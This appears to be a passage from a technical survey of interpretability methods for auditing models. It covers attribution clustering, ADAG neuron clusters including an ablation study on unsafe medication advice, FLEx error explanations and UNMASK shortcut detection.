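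Kamp and colleagues did not cluster their attributions, so nobody knows how often this happens in practice. An auditor could check for it by repeating the clustering with another attribution method. In Kamp and colleagues' artificial data, the method that differed most from the others always had the strongest position bias. An auditor could also train a copy of the model on shuffled labels. If a cluster also appears in the copy's attributions, it probably comes from the attribution method or the texts, not from what the model learned about the task.

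### Clustering texts by internal attributions

The closest counterpart to SpRAy for language models is the method in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). It clusters texts by how much each connection between the model's internal components contributed to the output. The list of connections is the same for every text, with about 10,000 entries for GPT-2 Small and about a million for Llama 3.1 8B. For each text, the method marks the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the attribution. It then compresses each text's marked list to 20 numbers and applies k-means.

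When they mixed texts from different tasks, every cluster contained texts from only one task. This is an easy test because texts from different tasks also look different, so clustering the texts themselves might have worked as well.

Variants of a single task were harder to separate. For each variant, Rai and colleagues first found a small set of connections that could reproduce the model's behaviour, then tested it on another variant. In seven of 136 pairs, neither set worked for the other variant, which is good evidence that the model processed the two differently. Clustering separated these pairs well, with between 87% and 100% of the texts falling into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. In the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

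The researchers did not study shortcuts. A model that relies on a shortcut for some texts may otherwise process them normally, so the difference could be as subtle as in the pairs where clustering failed. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants because an automatic criterion split the data too finely, but an auditor would not know that number.

### Clustering neurons with ADAG

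*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) clusters a model's neurons instead of its inputs. For each prompt, it selects the neurons that contribute enough to the leading candidates for the next token. It then lists how much each prompt token contributes to each selected neuron's activation, and separately how much the neuron contributes to each candidate.

Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. Let *a* be the cosine similarity of their input lists and *c* that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity for one prompt is the harmonic mean

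*s* = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*).

If two neurons respond to the same words (*a* = 0.9) but have quite different effects (*c* = 0.1), *s* is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. The researchers average *s* over the prompts in which both neurons appear and apply spectral clustering. Language models then write a label for each cluster. In a test with 64 clusters on questions about state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs when k-means was used on the combined lists.

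The largest experiment used 10,000 additions performed by Llama 3.1 8B and 256 clusters of neurons. Many clusters corresponded to rough rules. One was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140, and another mainly when the sum was even. This agrees with earlier research suggesting that the model adds numbers by combining many heuristics.

Arora and colleagues examined 18 + 24 in detail. They switched off more than 50 clusters one at a time, then doubled the activations of each. The top answer was always 42, and its probability never fell below 70%. Some of the smaller changes fit the labels. Switching off the cluster labelled "correct even operand sums" raised the probability of the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, compared with almost zero in most other runs. But switching off "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 93.8%, slightly higher than in many other runs.

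A label can describe when a cluster is active without predicting what will happen if someone switches the cluster off. Other clusters may support the same answer, so switching off several related ones together would be a better test than switching off one.

Changing a single cluster had much larger effects in a second experiment, which used a prompt that sometimes led the model to give unsafe advice about medication. The researchers formed 20 clusters from more than 150 variants of the prompt. With the original wording, 28% of 50 answers were unsafe. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Switching off the "pills" neurons also made more answers incoherent (21% instead of 5%), so its effect was probably not limited to safety.

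The cluster that correlated most strongly with unsafe answers across the variants (0.74) was less informative, because the share of unsafe answers rose both when the researchers switched the cluster off (46%) and when they doubled it (42%).

An auditor could use ADAG's neuron clusters to group predictions, which ADAG itself does not do. The total attribution of each neuron cluster would give 256 comparable numbers for every addition, and the auditor could then cluster the additions by these numbers. Arora and colleagues plotted such totals for individual clusters but did not cluster the additions. An expert would also have to check the machine-written labels, and the experts who did this task in *DECODE* often drew the boundaries between categories differently.

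### Clustering mistakes with FLEx

*FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also uses clusters to apply a few human judgements to many cases, but it does not cluster attributions. Its explanations are sentences people wrote about what the model did wrong.

The method starts with questions that the model answered incorrectly. It represents each question and answer by the model's final-layer activations at the last token, and groups these representations with k-means. An annotator then explains the mistake closest to the centre of each cluster, revising the explanation until the model answers that question correctly. If several attempts fail, the annotator moves on to the next closest mistake. Another language model condenses the verified explanations into a short text, which the user puts before every new question.

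Four to 11 explanations were enough. The table shows the average gain for 11 models, in percentage points, over simply asking the model to reason step by step. The last two columns come from a separate comparison of ways to choose the mistakes.

| Benchmark | Gain from FLEx | Mistakes chosen by k-means | Mistakes chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterBench (counterfactual reasoning) | 8.7 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
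| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5 | 1.6 | −5.7 |
| ReasonIF (following instructions) | 11.8 | 12.0 | 2.6 |

In the best case, a model's score on ReasonIF rose from 78.3% to 96.3%, which removed 83% of its errors. On GSM8K, sampling several answers and taking a majority vote worked better on average, with a gain of 3.6 points.

The advantage over random selection suggests that the clusters contain usefully different mistakes. It does not show that all the mistakes in a cluster share a cause, because the annotators verified each explanation only on its own example. The final text also applies to every question, so the method does not need to assign new questions to clusters.

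### Evidence on shortcuts in text

No study from 2026 appears to have clustered token attributions to find unknown shortcuts in a text classifier or language model and measured how many it found. Some work comes close. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) merges explanations of individual decisions into general rules, but it clusters concepts rather than token attributions. Rai and colleagues cluster attributions but do not look for shortcuts.

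Researchers can also search for shortcuts in text without using attributions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ask a language model to propose suspicious patterns as small programs that return true or false for any text, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". They keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then have a language model rewrite texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and measure whether the classifier's prediction changes.

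They applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, but RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on only six.

The programs can also label every text automatically. In a dataset of toxic comments, retraining with these labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as with labels assigned by hand. Matching this with attribution clustering would be hard, because an expert would still need to interpret the groups. But *UNMASK* can find only patterns that a language model proposes and can express as a program. Clusters of attributions might suggest other patterns, which the same rewriting test could check. Ravuru and Srivastava mention a 2022 method that compares attributions across datasets, but it works only if at least one dataset lacks the shortcut.
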